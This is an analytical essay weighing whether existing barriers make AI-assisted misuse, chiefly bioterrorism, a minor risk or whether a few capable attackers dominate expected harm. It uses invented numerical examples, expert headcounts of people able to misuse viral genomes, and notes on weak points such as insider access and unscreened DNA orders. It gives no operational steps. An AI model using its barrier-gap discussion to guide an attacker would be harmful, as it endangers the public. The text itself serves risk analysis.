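# Heavy-tailed harm and the rare capable attacker: a reply to the view that existing barriers make AI misuse a minor risk

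## Barriers, uplift and expected harm

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to do harm. Much of the debate about it concerns attacks that could kill very large numbers of people or cripple the computer systems a country runs on, and most of the evidence comes from biology and cyberattacks. General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can explain research papers, write software and help users work out why an experiment or program failed. Nearly everyone uses these abilities for ordinary purposes, but an attacker could use them too. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers released new models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons.

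Analysts disagree about how much help from AI adds to the danger, but few dispute that very large attacks are difficult to carry out or that most people who attempt them fail.

Some analysts make the barrier argument, which holds that practical obstacles already stop so many would-be mass attackers that help from AI adds little risk. Abi Olvera's *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* bases a version of this argument on interviews with biosecurity professionals who have decades of laboratory experience. It argues that biological weapons are hard to make and serve attackers poorly, because nobody can aim a virus or control when it spreads. An attacker who weighs these drawbacks will usually choose a bomb, a gun, a chemical weapon or a cyberattack. AI makes some steps toward a biological weapon easier, but because it also makes the alternatives easier, it "doesn't yet significantly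 change the calculus". Olvera allows that this could change, for instance if automated laboratories reduce the skill an attacker needs.

Others reply with the tail argument, that the few attackers who get past the obstacles account for most of the expected harm, so the failure of everyone else is little comfort. Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting engineered pandemics and blogs as jefftk (2023), concedes in *Out-of-distribution Bioattacks* that the deadliest biological attack by an individual or small group killed only five people. But Kaufman expects future attackers to be different, a few "highly capable and careful people" who believe the planet would be better off without humans and would see no point in a smaller attack. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, makes the related point in *The Adolescence of Technology* that mass killing takes both motive and ability,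 which few people have had together. Amodei writes that the motive "only has to materialize once", even if it is extremely rare.

### The terms

A barrier is anything that stops or deters a would-be attacker: lack of skill, materials or money, the difficulty of keeping a plan secret, or not wanting to do it. The effect of some barriers depends on the attacker's skill. Laboratory work defeats beginners far more often than it defeats trained biologists, so the people who get through are more skilled, on average, than the people who try. Other barriers work about equally well against everyone, as a vaccine does once most of a population has had it. Amodei suggests that ability and motive could be negatively correlated, because a person able to release a plague probably has a doctorate, a promising career and a lot to lose. If so, lack of motive holds back the skilled more than the unskilled,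 and it prevents many of the attacks that observers think technical difficulty prevents.

Uplift is the increase in an attacker's chance of success, or in the harm done, that comes from using AI rather than other available tools. A person who would have found the same answer with a search engine has gained nothing from the model, so uplift studies compare people who have AI with people who have, say, only the internet. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes dividing performance with AI by performance without it, so that 1 means no gain and 5 means a fivefold gain. This ratio makes different tasks comparable but omits the baseline, and the example below shows how much that can matter. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label, partly because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support.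 Novice uplift is the help AI gives to people without relevant training, and expert uplift is the help it gives to people who already have that training. Which of the two is larger is still debated, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes.

Expected harm is the harm of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over all outcomes. For a population of attackers the sum runs over groups:

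expected harm = sum over groups of (number of attackers × chance that each succeeds × harm if one succeeds)

AI can act on any of the three factors. *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI* (2024) pairs each attack scenario with a version in which the attacker uses AI. The risk rises if AI raises either the probability or the consequence, provided the other does not fall by more. This condition is needed because probability and consequence are linked. For example, a more dangerous strain of a bacterium is harder to obtain, which lowers the attacker's chance of success, and it may provoke a stronger public health response, which limits the damage.

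The number of attackers should be considered separately from their average success rate, because newcomers can lower that rate while adding to the harm. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which estimates losses from cyberattacks, counts the extra attempts that AI brings in separately from those that would have happened anyway. In its model, AI draws less skilled people toward the most demanding kinds of intrusion, where most of them fail and they succeed less often than established attackers. A few of the new attempts still succeed, so total harm rises even though the average success rate for those intrusions falls.

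Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, extends the same calculation for lone attackers who try to start an epidemic. For each of three groups, sorted by scientific training, Righetti estimates how many such people there are, what share could make a dangerous virus, what share the authorities or other defences would still stop, and what share would try in a given year. The calculation also includes how often a release would grow into an epidemic and how many people the epidemic would kill. The arithmetic is simple, but the inputs are hard to estimate, and several rest on expert judgement because the events have never happened.

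### Two kinds of heavy tail

A distribution has a heavy tail when rare, extreme cases make up a large share of the total. Among a thousand novelists, for example, a few may account for most of the book sales. Body weight does not have a heavy tail. The heaviest of a thousand adults makes up only a fraction of one percent of their combined weight.

Many heavy tails roughly follow a power law, in which the chance of an event larger than size x is proportional to x raised to the power −α, where α is the tail exponent. When α is 1, events ten times as large are ten times as rare, and each tenfold band of sizes adds as much to the expected total as the band below it. When α is less than 1, larger bands add more, and the average depends mostly on the size of the largest possible event.

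In the debate about misuse, both the harm done per attack and the capability of attackers can have heavy tails. Capability means skill, resources and persistence, and a capable actor is a person or group far above the typical would-be attacker in these respects. Either quantity can have a heavy tail without the other. Contagion can turn a clumsy release into a large outbreak, so harm can have a heavy tail even if every attacker is equally unskilled. Conversely, a few burglars may be far better than the rest, but the harm from each burglary is limited by what the house contains.

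Models differ in where they place the heavy tail. Righetti uses the same estimate of deaths from an epidemic, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million, whoever starts it, so training changes only an attacker's chance of starting one. Sandberg and Nelson, in *Who Should We Fear More* (2020), assume instead that the "power" of biological attackers follows a power law, and ask who is likely to be behind an event if one occurs. Risk is most concentrated in people who are extremely capable and also want to cause a great deal of harm. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) argues that, in hacking, a new AI tool has a larger impact if it appeals to someone like this. The paper lists a wider pool of attackers as a separate reason why impact might grow.

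### An invented example

Suppose that 1,000 people set out to attack. Of these, 990 are ordinary attackers, each with a 5% chance of killing 10 people. The remaining 10 are capable actors, each with a 2% chance of killing 100,000. The expected deaths are:

- ordinary attackers: 990 × 0.05 × 10 = 495
- capable actors: 10 × 0.02 × 100,000 = 20,000

Barriers stop about 95% of attempts. The ten capable actors fail more often than the others because they attempt something harder, but they account for 20,000 of the 20,495 expected deaths, or about 98%.

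Expected harm is an average over all possible outcomes, and it can differ greatly from the usual outcome. The chance that all ten capable actors fail is 0.98^10, or about 82%. So in roughly four cases out of five, an observer would count about fifty small attacks and about 500 deaths, and could reasonably report that the barriers were holding. A mean success rate of 5% is average-case evidence, meaning evidence about typical attackers. It would be accurate here, but almost useless for finding where the expected deaths come from.

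The example shows which figures the conclusion depends on, and changing them one at a time gives very different answers. It proves nothing about the world, because its numbers are made up and anyone can make a small group dominate a sum by giving it large enough figures.

| Change to the example | Expected deaths, 990 ordinary attackers | Expected deaths, 10 capable actors | Capable actors' share |
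|---|---|---|---|
| None | 495 | 20,000 | 98% |
| Capable actors succeed 1 time in 100,000 | 495 | 10 | 2% |
| Capable actors kill 1,000 when they succeed | 495 | 200 | 29% |
| AI doubles ordinary attackers' chance to 10% | 990 | 20,000 | 95% |
| AI raises capable actors' chance from 2% to 2.2% | 495 | 22,000 | 98% |
| AI also gives each ordinary attacker a 0.1% chance of killing 100,000 | 99,495 | 20,000 | 17% |

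A defender of the barrier argument would dispute the second and third rows. If the worst attacks are close to impossible even for skilled people, or if they kill thousands at most, the tail shrinks and the many small attackers matter again. With 100,000 deaths per success, the ten capable attackers still account for more than half of the expected harm as long as each has a better than about 1 in 2,000 chance of succeeding. Past cases are too few to easily distinguish a chance of 1 in 50 from 1 in 2,000. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology says in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history.

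The last three rows add the effect of AI. Doubling the ordinary attackers' chance of success is a large relative uplift, and it adds 495 expected deaths. Raising the capable actors' chance by a tenth adds 2,000, though most trials would struggle to detect an uplift that small. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) draw the same distinction for real actors in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*. States and similarly equipped groups may gain less from AI in relative terms because they start from a high level, but a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms when they combine it with specialist staff and advanced facilities.

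The last row reverses the earlier result. Once 990 people have even a one-in-a-thousand chance at the largest kind of harm, they carry most of the risk. This is close to Amodei's main worry, the "disturbed loner" whom AI raises to the level of a trained virologist, with the existing expert as a secondary concern. Kaufman's careful extremist needs less help than this loner. The argument is still about the tail of harm, but it no longer depends on a tail of attackers, and supporting it would require evidence of novice uplift.

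Someone can believe that barriers are strong without believing that all attackers matter equally. Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that one step in developing a novel, self-spreading biological agent is vastly harder than the others, and that neither biotechnology nor AI does much to ease it. On this view, only a highly resourced actor who means to do harm could produce the worst outcomes, so the barriers that stop novices leave nearly all of the catastrophic risk with a few actors. Montague therefore recommends using intelligence work to look for the large footprint of such an actor's programme, and giving less weight to controls on the many small users of biotechnology.

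So the dispute is about whether figures like the 2% and the 100,000 are realistic, and how AI changes them. The answer depends partly on how unevenly past deaths were spread among attacks, and past successes among attackers. It also depends on whether AI gives more help to the few capable attackers or to the many novices, both in trials and in recorded misuse. The hardest question is whether any amount of evidence about typical attackers can set an upper limit on the worst case.

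## The case that existing barriers make AI uplift matter little

Defenders of the barrier argument would first question the invented example, which gives each of ten capable attackers a 2% chance of killing 100,000 people. The example assumes that such attackers exist and would choose a weapon that could kill that many. Biosecurity practitioners tend to doubt both assumptions, partly because of what past attackers did and partly because of what laboratory work is like.

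### Why so few people try

Olvera began by asking her interviewees why biological attacks are so rare. By her count, the anthrax letters of 2001 are the only fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s. The other incidents she lists killed nobody: a salmonella attack meant to sway a local election, a release of fruit flies against California crops, and two attempted attacks with ricin letters.

The practitioners attribute much of this to the weapons themselves. A government that wants to release a virus must first protect its own people, and it can hardly vaccinate a country without revealing the plan. Smaller groups have less to protect, but easier weapons still suit them better. In *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, Mauroni, who writes about policy on weapons of mass destruction, applies this point to the lone attacker, asking why an angry person with a high-school education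 would secretly pursue a weapon that may well not work when a rifle is easy to buy. Mauroni also sees no reason for a hostile state to ask an AI model for a novel agent, because older ones would serve it well enough. Mauroni challenges anyone to name an existing terrorist group with such aims, and would rather see public money go to natural pandemics, which are far more probable and could affect tens of millions of people.

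Olvera's claim that AI leaves an attacker's choice of weapon roughly unchanged depends on AI helping about equally with every kind of attack, which it might not. If a lack of advice holds back biological attackers more than bombers, a tool that gives advice makes biological attacks relatively more attractive, even though it helps with both. Olvera replies that a lack of advice rarely stops people.

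### Know-how that people gain only by practice

Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* points out that instructions for most of the relevant techniques have been published for decades. The instructions leave out tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain by practice and cannot fully write down. Olvera compares biology to plumbing or surgery, which people learn by working beside someone experienced. A written procedure may tell the reader to handle a sample gently, but how gently depends on the material and the equipment, and a beginner who ruins the sample often cannot tell why. Money does not solve the problem quickly. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had an estimated $1 billion and a team of specialists, but it harmed nobody when it sprayed what it believed was anthrax from a rooftop.

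Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who teaches biodefence at George Mason University, thinks analysts have been making the same mistake since the 1980s. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, an article in the *Georgetown Journal of International Affairs*, she writes that they have expected each new technology to let untrained groups make biological weapons, including synthetic biology, DNA synthesis, the gene-editing tool CRISPR and now AI. She calls this the "de-skilling" narrative. In her reading, past weapons programmes struggled less with access to technology than with building up tacit knowledge, fitting the stages of the work together, and adapting other people's methods to their own sites.

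Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's main example is a Soviet anthrax weapon. An institute in Russia designed it and sent extensive instructions and samples to a production plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. The plant took five years to produce the weapon. Its staff filled the gaps in their knowledge only when the institute's scientists came to work alongside them, and adapting the process to local conditions took three more years of experiments. The finished weapon differed from the original design. Since professionals with complete instructions and state backing needed years of work and hands-on help, she sees little reason to think that better instructions from a chatbot would be enough for an amateur. A beginner cannot tell which of the model's suggestions are wrong, and although an expert can, the expert still has to test them at the bench.

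However, the Soviet plant eventually succeeded, so missing know-how delayed a determined state by several years but did not stop it.

The history of failed forecasts is harder to interpret than it looks. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris, 2014) had already treated de-skilling as one of five "myths" in policy debates about synthetic biology, a field whose founders set out to make living things easier to engineer. A companion paper by the same researchers, *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, describes the awkward position this creates. There is less to fear from misuse if tacit knowledge still matters, because outsiders cannot easily use the field's methods, but more to fear if the engineers succeed in making that knowledge unnecessary. The low risk therefore depends on the engineers falling short of their own goal.

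No wave of attacks appeared after the 1980s. But if lack of motive kept the number of attacks near zero, laboratory work could have become much easier over the same period without a noticeable change in that number. Batalis raises this problem in Transformer, arguing that with so few cases, it is very hard to tell whether lack of knowledge or something else stops people.

In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, published in October 2026, Jia, Bostock and Mak of SecureBio, a pandemic-preparedness non-profit, and four colleagues challenge the idea that tacit knowledge is a barrier. They argue that the term lumps together skills of very different difficulty, which they rank by how long people take to learn them. Basic manual techniques take days with supervision and weeks without it. Learning to follow a whole procedure, or to recognise the common ways it fails, takes weeks to months.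 Only diagnosing undocumented failures takes years to learn, and they suspect that most writing on tacit knowledge is really about this kind of expert judgement. Their central claim is that the simplest route to misuse needs only the easier skills.

Jia and colleagues argue that ordinary people can learn these skills, citing the 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences that US institutions awarded in 2022 and the 7,500 students, some still at school, who enter the genetic engineering competition iGEM each year. But most of those people had a teacher or a team to help them, and an attacker working in secret would have neither. The claim that the easy skills are enough matters more, and here the two sides are partly describing different tasks. The SecureBio scientists write about producing a pathogen in a laboratory, while Ben Ouagrham-Gormley counts every stage from choosing an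 agent to spreading it, and complains that most assessments stop after the first. The later stages give less protection against an agent that spreads from person to person, because the attacker doesn't have to expose every victim directly.

The two sides also disagree about whether AI can supply tacit knowledge. Jasper Götting of SecureBio suggested to Transformer that people may call some knowledge tacit only because nobody can hold so many scattered facts in mind without years of experience, though a language model can. Götting came to this view after an OpenAI model outscored 94% of expert virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Olvera calls the same test one of the few serious attempts to measure practical knowledge, but leaves open whether it covers enough physical skill to predict what people could do at the bench. In the trial described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance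 on Novice Performance in Biology*, models did not substantially increase the number of novices who completed complex laboratory work. That fits the practitioners' view, but Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that the models had often given wrong advice, a barrier that better models would remove.

Even the most sceptical experts Olvera interviewed expected that general-purpose laboratory robots, guided by AI, could eventually make expertise much easier to pass on. She thinks some obstacles would remain, because no legitimate automated laboratory would carry out the dangerous steps for a customer. That assumes such laboratories are properly regulated, and she notes that the rules do not exist yet.

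### How many people could do it

Two of the experts who advised Olvera estimated how many Americans have the means to misuse viral genomes. Matt Sharkey of RAND, a US research organisation, put the number at thousands to tens of thousands, while Michael Montague, of the Archimedes Network and the Quantum Biology Institute, put it at 40 to 70. Both started with a large group of people with biological training and narrowed it down.

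| | Sharkey | Montague |
|---|---|---|
| Starting group | About 100,000 university faculty and doctoral students | 400,000 to 700,000, including industry scientists and technicians |
| Share with the right equipment | 20–30% | 10% |
| Share with the specialised knowledge | About a third | 10% |
| Share who could work unsupervised for long enough | No cut | 1% |
| Result | 6,000 to 10,000 in universities; 1.5 to 3 times as many with the private sector | 40 to 70 |

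The table omits Sharkey's figure of three-quarters with basic genetic skills because his total does not seem to depend on it. Applying it as a further cut would leave 15,000 to 22,500 people with skills and equipment, compared with Olvera's 20,000 to 30,000.

Montague's technical cuts are harsher than Sharkey's, but he applies them to a much larger group, so the two differences nearly cancel. Without the last cut, Montague's method gives 4,000 to 7,000 people, close to Sharkey's figure for universities. Most of the gap therefore comes from one assumption, that only one person in a hundred could use a laboratory for several hundred days without a colleague noticing. Olvera reports that the two experts disagreed about this, particularly about whether anyone would notice work done at night. They also disagreed about how hard one laboratory step is.

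Multiplying the shares treats them as independent, but they are probably related. People who can work unsupervised for months are often senior scientists who run their own laboratories, and who are also more likely to have the equipment and knowledge. If everyone with unsupervised access had both, Montague's figure would rise to between 4,000 and 7,000. The true number is presumably above 40 but below that range.

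The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of what AI could change. AI could most plausibly remove the cut for specialised knowledge, but it would do little about the equipment or the watchful colleagues. If AI supplied all of that knowledge, Sharkey's university figure would triple, to between 20,000 and 30,000, and Montague's would grow tenfold, to between 400 and 700. These are generous estimates of the effect on trained people, but they leave out untrained people because both experts started from people with a background in biology.

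Both estimates count people who could attack, regardless of motive, and nearly all of them never would. Olvera adopts the higher figure as a rough order of magnitude, so her version of the barrier argument doesn't need capable people to be extremely scarce. If tens of thousands of Americans could misuse a viral genome and almost none has tried, the main reasons must be lack of motive and the availability of easier weapons.

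### Stopping misuse outside the model

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a compatible view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal, but over decades and under human control. They argue that the main defences against misuse have to be downstream of the model, at the points where an attacker must act on its output.

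Narayanan and Kapoor argue that harm depends on context the model usually lacks. In their example, an attacker sends fake emails to a company's employees to steal passwords. The attacker gathers public information, picks targets and writes a persuasive message. Each step looks like ordinary marketing, and only the attacker's plan connects them. A model has to write persuasive emails to be useful to honest customers, so it will sometimes help a thief. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training work regardless of who wrote the message. For biological weapons, Narayanan and Kapoor place the equivalent defences at procurement and screening, where an attacker has to obtain physical materials. They add that training a model to refuse harmful requests makes misuse somewhat harder for casual attackers, but motivated adversaries can train their own tools.

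A barrier at procurement works the same way whether the attacker learned the method from a model, a textbook or a doctoral supervisor. If it is strong, AI uplift earlier in the process matters less. But Narayanan and Kapoor describe where defences should be, and they don't show that those defences are already in place. Transformer reported in early 2026 that no US law required companies that make custom DNA to screen customers' orders, though two senators had introduced a bill to change that.

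In a part of the essay that bears directly on the tail argument, Narayanan and Kapoor reject basing policy on the probability of an AI catastrophe multiplied by the harm it would cause. They think a sound probability needs either a set of similar past events, as insurers have for car accidents, or a precise model, as a poker player has. Forecasters of AI risk have neither, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. Pellat, Bommasani and colleagues, including Kapoor, had made a related complaint in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, first posted in December 2024, which judged that research on whether AI raises biological risk was still at an early stage.

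The two expert counts support this objection, since Sharkey and Montague differ by a factor of a hundred or more on a question much simpler than the probability of a catastrophe. But the objection weakens both sides, because anyone who thinks AI adds little risk has also estimated a probability, even if they never write it down. Narayanan and Kapoor say they are describing the median outcome and have not tried to put probabilities on others. Someone who accepts the tail argument can agree with them about the median, since the few capable attackers usually fail in the invented example too.

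### What the sceptics can say about the capable few

Apart from that objection to the arithmetic, none of these writers offers a full reply to the tail argument, but their points together make one. It starts with how few people may be capable of an attack. Suppose that one capable person in 100,000 attempts an attack each year, a rate chosen only for illustration. With Sharkey's 10,000 people, that means one attempt every ten years, and with Montague's 70, one in about 1,400 years. If Montague is right, the tail of capable attackers may exist in theory but have almost no one in it.

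The qualities that make these people capable also put them in institutions, where colleagues and supervisors can see what they do. An expert who leaves to work alone avoids that scrutiny but loses the institution's equipment and much of the know-how. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley stresses that no one person holds all the knowledge such a project needs. Some of it belongs to teams and is lost when they break up. Recruiting a team restores the know-how but adds people who could give the plan away. Secrecy hampers large programmes too. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley cites Iraq, the Soviet Union and Aum Shinrikyo as cases where the prospect of an inspection or a police visit led a programme to stop work for a time, move equipment or destroy stocks. She therefore considers inspections worthwhile even when they catch nobody.

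Capable people have the same easier ways to cause harm as everyone else, and usually less reason to use them. According to Transformer, the United States produces nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. David Manheim, founder of the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, told the magazine that most people do not want to commit terrorism because "they're busy."

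The last part of the reply is that capable people need AI least, because they already know most of what a model could tell them. So even if a few experts account for most of the expected harm, they may have done so before AI arrived, and AI could still add little harm. This reply separates that added harm from total risk, which the tail argument is often about.

The reply only works if AI gives capable people almost no help. In the invented example, raising the ten capable actors' chance of success from 2% to about 2.05% would add as many expected deaths as doubling the chance for all 990 ordinary attackers. A model that saved a trained scientist a few weeks of failed experiments might raise that scientist's chance by more than this. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley accepts that AI may help experts diagnose problems but denies that it removes the need for hands-on testing, a position that easily allows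 for an increase of a fortieth.

Mauroni sets aside Bruce Ivins, the US Army anthrax researcher whom the FBI held responsible for the 2001 letters, and then asks whether an untrained loner could carry out such an attack. Excluding Ivins makes the sceptic's case easier, because he had the training and institutional setting that the barrier argument relies on to keep capable people in check. If the FBI was right, the one fatal attack in Olvera's count came from inside a government laboratory, and Ivins needed no AI to carry it out. Most of the biosecurity experts who spoke to Transformer also said they worried more about sophisticated actors than about novices, and the article's example of someone AI might help to succeed is a disgruntled virology postdoc.

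## The reply that a few capable attackers carry most of the risk

Ivins's job had already put him past most of the barriers that stop other people. After the FBI identified him as its suspect, the US Department of Defense asked a panel of advisers to review the security of its biological laboratories. The panel's main finding, published in the Defense Science Board's *Department of Defense Biological Safety and Security Program* (2009), was that "a determined adversary cannot be prevented from obtaining very dangerous biological materials", whether from military laboratories or elsewhere.

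The panel judged the military laboratories at least as safe and secure as comparable ones elsewhere, but thought that an insider could probably take material out unnoticed and that countermeasures could only make this "difficult and uncertain". It was much less worried about covert intruders, partly because layers of defence helped to deter them. The defences therefore did much more against outsiders than against a trusted employee. However, the finding covers only one barrier, and a person who has obtained a dangerous organism can still fail at any later stage.

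Kaufman's version of the tail argument is about motive. Terrorists use fear as a political tool, but the careful extremists Kaufman has in mind want humanity gone. Kaufman says "they're not movie villains", and so they would see a smaller attack as pointless suffering.

Richard Moulange, then of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, focuses more on which attackers AI helps. He told Wiblin (2026) on the 80,000 Hours podcast that researchers had concentrated too much on novices. He and his colleagues had compared novices, highly capable individuals such as Ivins, and groups at three levels of capability, and concluded that "the uplift really comes in the middle". People in the middle are skilled but cannot yet do everything an attack requires. They include doctoral students, so they are far more capable than a typical would-be attacker.

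### The argument in steps

None of these people sets out the whole tail argument. A strong version would run as follows:

1. The right measure of a risk is its expected harm, even if the usual outcome is much milder.
2. The worst attacks would do many times more harm than typical ones.
3. Would-be attackers differ widely in capability, and the qualities that help someone past one barrier also help at most of the others.
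4. When attackers differ in this way, most of those who get past a long series of barriers are capable people, even if capable people are a small minority of those who try.
5. Some capable people want to cause harm on the largest scale.
6. AI gives these people real help, and it does not raise untrained people to their level.

The conclusion is that a few capable attackers account for most of the expected harm, and that most of the harm AI adds comes through them.

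Most of these steps are empirical. Evidence could show that the worst attacks are not so much worse than the rest, that skill at one barrier does not carry over to others, that almost no capable person wants mass death, or that AI helps novices more than it helps capable attackers. Using expected harm is a choice about how to measure risk, which Narayanan and Kapoor reject for AI catastrophes. The claim about who gets past a series of barriers is mathematical and holds whenever the gap in capability is large enough and there are enough barriers.

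"Some capable people" could also mean one person in a generation or hundreds, and the argument is much weaker if it means only one.

Wiblin suggested picturing who gains most from AI with an S-shaped curve that relates an attacker's expertise to the chance of success. Advice makes little difference at the bottom, where people fail anyway, or at the top, where they succeed anyway. For illustration, suppose AI triples an attacker's odds of success. A 1% chance becomes about 3%, a 50% chance becomes 75%, and a 99% chance becomes 99.7%. The person in the middle gains 25 percentage points, and the others gain two or less.

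Which people are in the middle depends on the task. Wiblin thought that in the hardest projects, which nobody has yet managed, only a state programme would be close enough to success for AI to matter, while in the simplest chemical attacks novices might gain most. Moulange's view therefore supports the tail argument only for attacks of intermediate difficulty or harder.

### Why multiplying barriers can mislead

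People often reason that an attack that has to get past several strong barriers must have a tiny chance of success. If there are five barriers, each stops 80% of attackers, and every attacker is alike, the share who get past all five is 0.2^5, or 0.032%. Out of 100,000 attackers, 32 succeed.

Now suppose that attackers differ. One percent are capable and pass each barrier with probability 0.9, while the rest pass each with probability 0.193. The average pass rate is 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.193, or about 0.2, so each barrier would still stop 80% of the whole population. But the share who get past all five is now

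0.01 × 0.9^5 + 0.99 × 0.193^5 = 0.0059 + 0.0003 = 0.0062

or 0.62%. This is about 19 times as many as before, and the capable 1% supply about 96% of them. The change happens gradually, as the table shows for 100,000 attackers.

| Barriers passed | Capable attackers left | Other attackers left | Capable share of those left | Pass rate among those who reached the latest barrier | Number left if all attackers were alike |
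|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 99,000 | 1% | – | 100,000 |
| 1 | 900 | 19,107 | 4.5% | 20% | 20,000 |
| 2 | 810 | 3,688 | 18% | 22% | 4,000 |
| 3 | 729 | 712 | 51% | 32% | 800 |
| 4 | 656 | 137 | 83% | 55% | 160 |
| 5 | 590 | 27 | 96% | 78% | 32 |

The fifth barrier is as strong as the first and would stop 80% of the original population. But it stops only 22% of the people who reach it, because most of them are capable.

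Passing a barrier is evidence of skill. The odds that a randomly chosen attacker is capable are 1 to 99. A capable attacker is about 4.7 times as likely as another attacker to pass any given barrier (0.9 divided by 0.193), so each success multiplies the odds by 4.7. After five successes, the odds are about 22 to 1 that the attacker is capable. Someone who knew only that an attacker had passed four barriers should expect them to do well at the next one.

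Demographers know this effect well. *Heterogeneity's Ruses* (Vaupel and Yashin, 1985) showed that a mixture of just two groups can produce almost all of the misleading patterns that arise when members of a population drop out at different rates. In one of its examples, the rate at which released prisoners reoffend falls with time since release. This can happen even if no individual prisoner is reforming, because those most likely to reoffend may do so early, leaving a group with a lower rate.

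Multiplying the pass rates in the fifth column of the table gives the right answer, apart from rounding, because each rate describes the people who actually reach that barrier. The mistake is to use the whole population's rate at every step. Analysts may have little choice, though, since hardly anyone has observed attackers at the later stages.

The error grows quickly with the number of barriers. With ten barriers instead of five, and the same two groups, the simple calculation gives about one success in 10 million attempts. The correct figure is about one in 290, 34,000 times higher.

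Estimates of the risk of nuclear terrorism vary widely. In *The Atomic Terrorist* (2008), the political scientist John Mueller treats an attack as a series of independent barriers, including obtaining the uranium, recruiting specialists and keeping the plan secret for a long time. Downes and Hobbs (2017), in *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk*, report that Mueller put the annual probability of an attack at one in three billion, while another analyst, Graham Allison, put it above one in two. Bunn and Wier, in *Terrorist Nuclear Weapon Construction*, concluded that a well-organised and sophisticated group could be capable of an attack. The disagreement is partly about which group to consider, since the average chance across groups can be low even if the best-prepared group has a much higher one.

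Downes and Hobbs criticise many of these models for treating terrorist groups as interchangeable. They compare Aum Shinrikyo, which operated mainly in a rich country with effective police, with al-Qaeda, which worked across borders and at times had direct help from a state. The two groups would have met different barriers and had different means of getting past them. Downes and Hobbs think nobody has enough data to put a meaningful number on the risk, so they do not conclude that the higher estimates are right. They think models are more useful for finding out where experts disagree.

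Computer security offers better data. Frei (2013) compared several kinds of security product and found that they tended to miss the same attacks, so significantly more attacks got through several layers than if the products had failed independently. The study measured attacks, not the people behind them, but the arithmetic is the same. A forum post, *When is defense in depth unhelpful?*, argues that a sufficiently capable attacker may get through any number of weaker layers with very little extra effort.

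Adding barriers works better if they test different abilities. Littlewood and Strigini (2004) apply methods from reliability engineering to this problem in *Redundancy and diversity in security*. They note that security specialists commonly think repeating the same defence is useless against a systematic attack, and examine how far protection depends on the layers being independent.

Barriers can also favour different people, and multiplying the average pass rates then overstates how many get through. The share who pass two barriers equals the product of the average pass rates plus the covariance between them, which is positive if the same people tend to do well at both and negative if those who do well at one tend to do badly at the other. Suppose half of all attackers work alone, with a 35% chance of keeping a plan secret and a 5% chance of managing the laboratory work. The other half work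 in teams, and their chances are reversed. Each barrier still stops 80% of attackers on average, but only 1.75% pass both, compared with the 4% that multiplying would give.

This is the sceptics' best answer to the derivation, and it fits Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's point that know-how belongs to teams, whose members can also give a plan away. No study has measured how real attackers' chances of passing one barrier relate to their chances of passing another. Money, patience and careful planning probably help at almost every barrier, which supports the tail argument. Secrecy is the most likely exception, because people at the institutions that supply equipment and expertise can notice what an attacker is doing.

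The result also depends heavily on the 0.9 chance that a capable attacker passes each barrier. If that chance were only 0.5, and each barrier still stopped 80% of attackers on average, then 0.06% of attackers would get past all five, and about half of those would be capable attackers. Barriers that stop everyone equally would reduce the number who get through without changing the proportion who are capable.

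### Whether capability and intent coincide

The 1% in the example is the share of people attempting an attack who are capable, so it already reflects motive. If capable people rarely want to do mass harm, the share should be smaller. The next table varies this share and adjusts the other attackers' pass rate so that each barrier still stops 80% on average.

| Capable share of those who try | Share of all attackers who pass five barriers | Capable share of those who pass |
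|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.62% | 96% |
| 0.1% | 0.09% | 65% |
| 0.01% | 0.04% | 16% |

The argument can therefore hold even if few capable people want to attack. If only one in a thousand of those who try is capable, capable people still carry out most of the successful attacks. At one in ten thousand they do not, although they could still cause most of the deaths if their attacks were much larger.

There are good reasons to expect few attackers to be capable. Capable people have careers to lose, so in Amodei's view only pure malice, an intense grievance or some instability would move them to attack. Groups face a similar constraint. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, point out that many terrorist groups rely on local communities for recruits and money, and that indiscriminate killing would drive these supporters away. If so, the support that makes a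 group capable also gives it a reason to avoid such killing.

The exceptions Amodei lists include Ivins, Theodore Kaczynski, a mathematician who carried out bombings for nearly 20 years before the FBI caught him, and Aum Shinrikyo, which killed 14 people with sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995. All three combined unusual ability with a willingness to kill. But Kaczynski mailed bombs to chosen individuals, and the anthrax letters went to politicians and journalists. Neither man seems to have wanted thousands of deaths. Aum fits the tail argument better because it had apocalyptic beliefs, money and scientists, but it still fell far short of mass killing.

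Amodei thinks none of them used a contagious agent because they could not make or obtain one. That may be true of the cult, but a simpler explanation for Kaczynski and Ivins is that a contagious disease would not have served their purposes.

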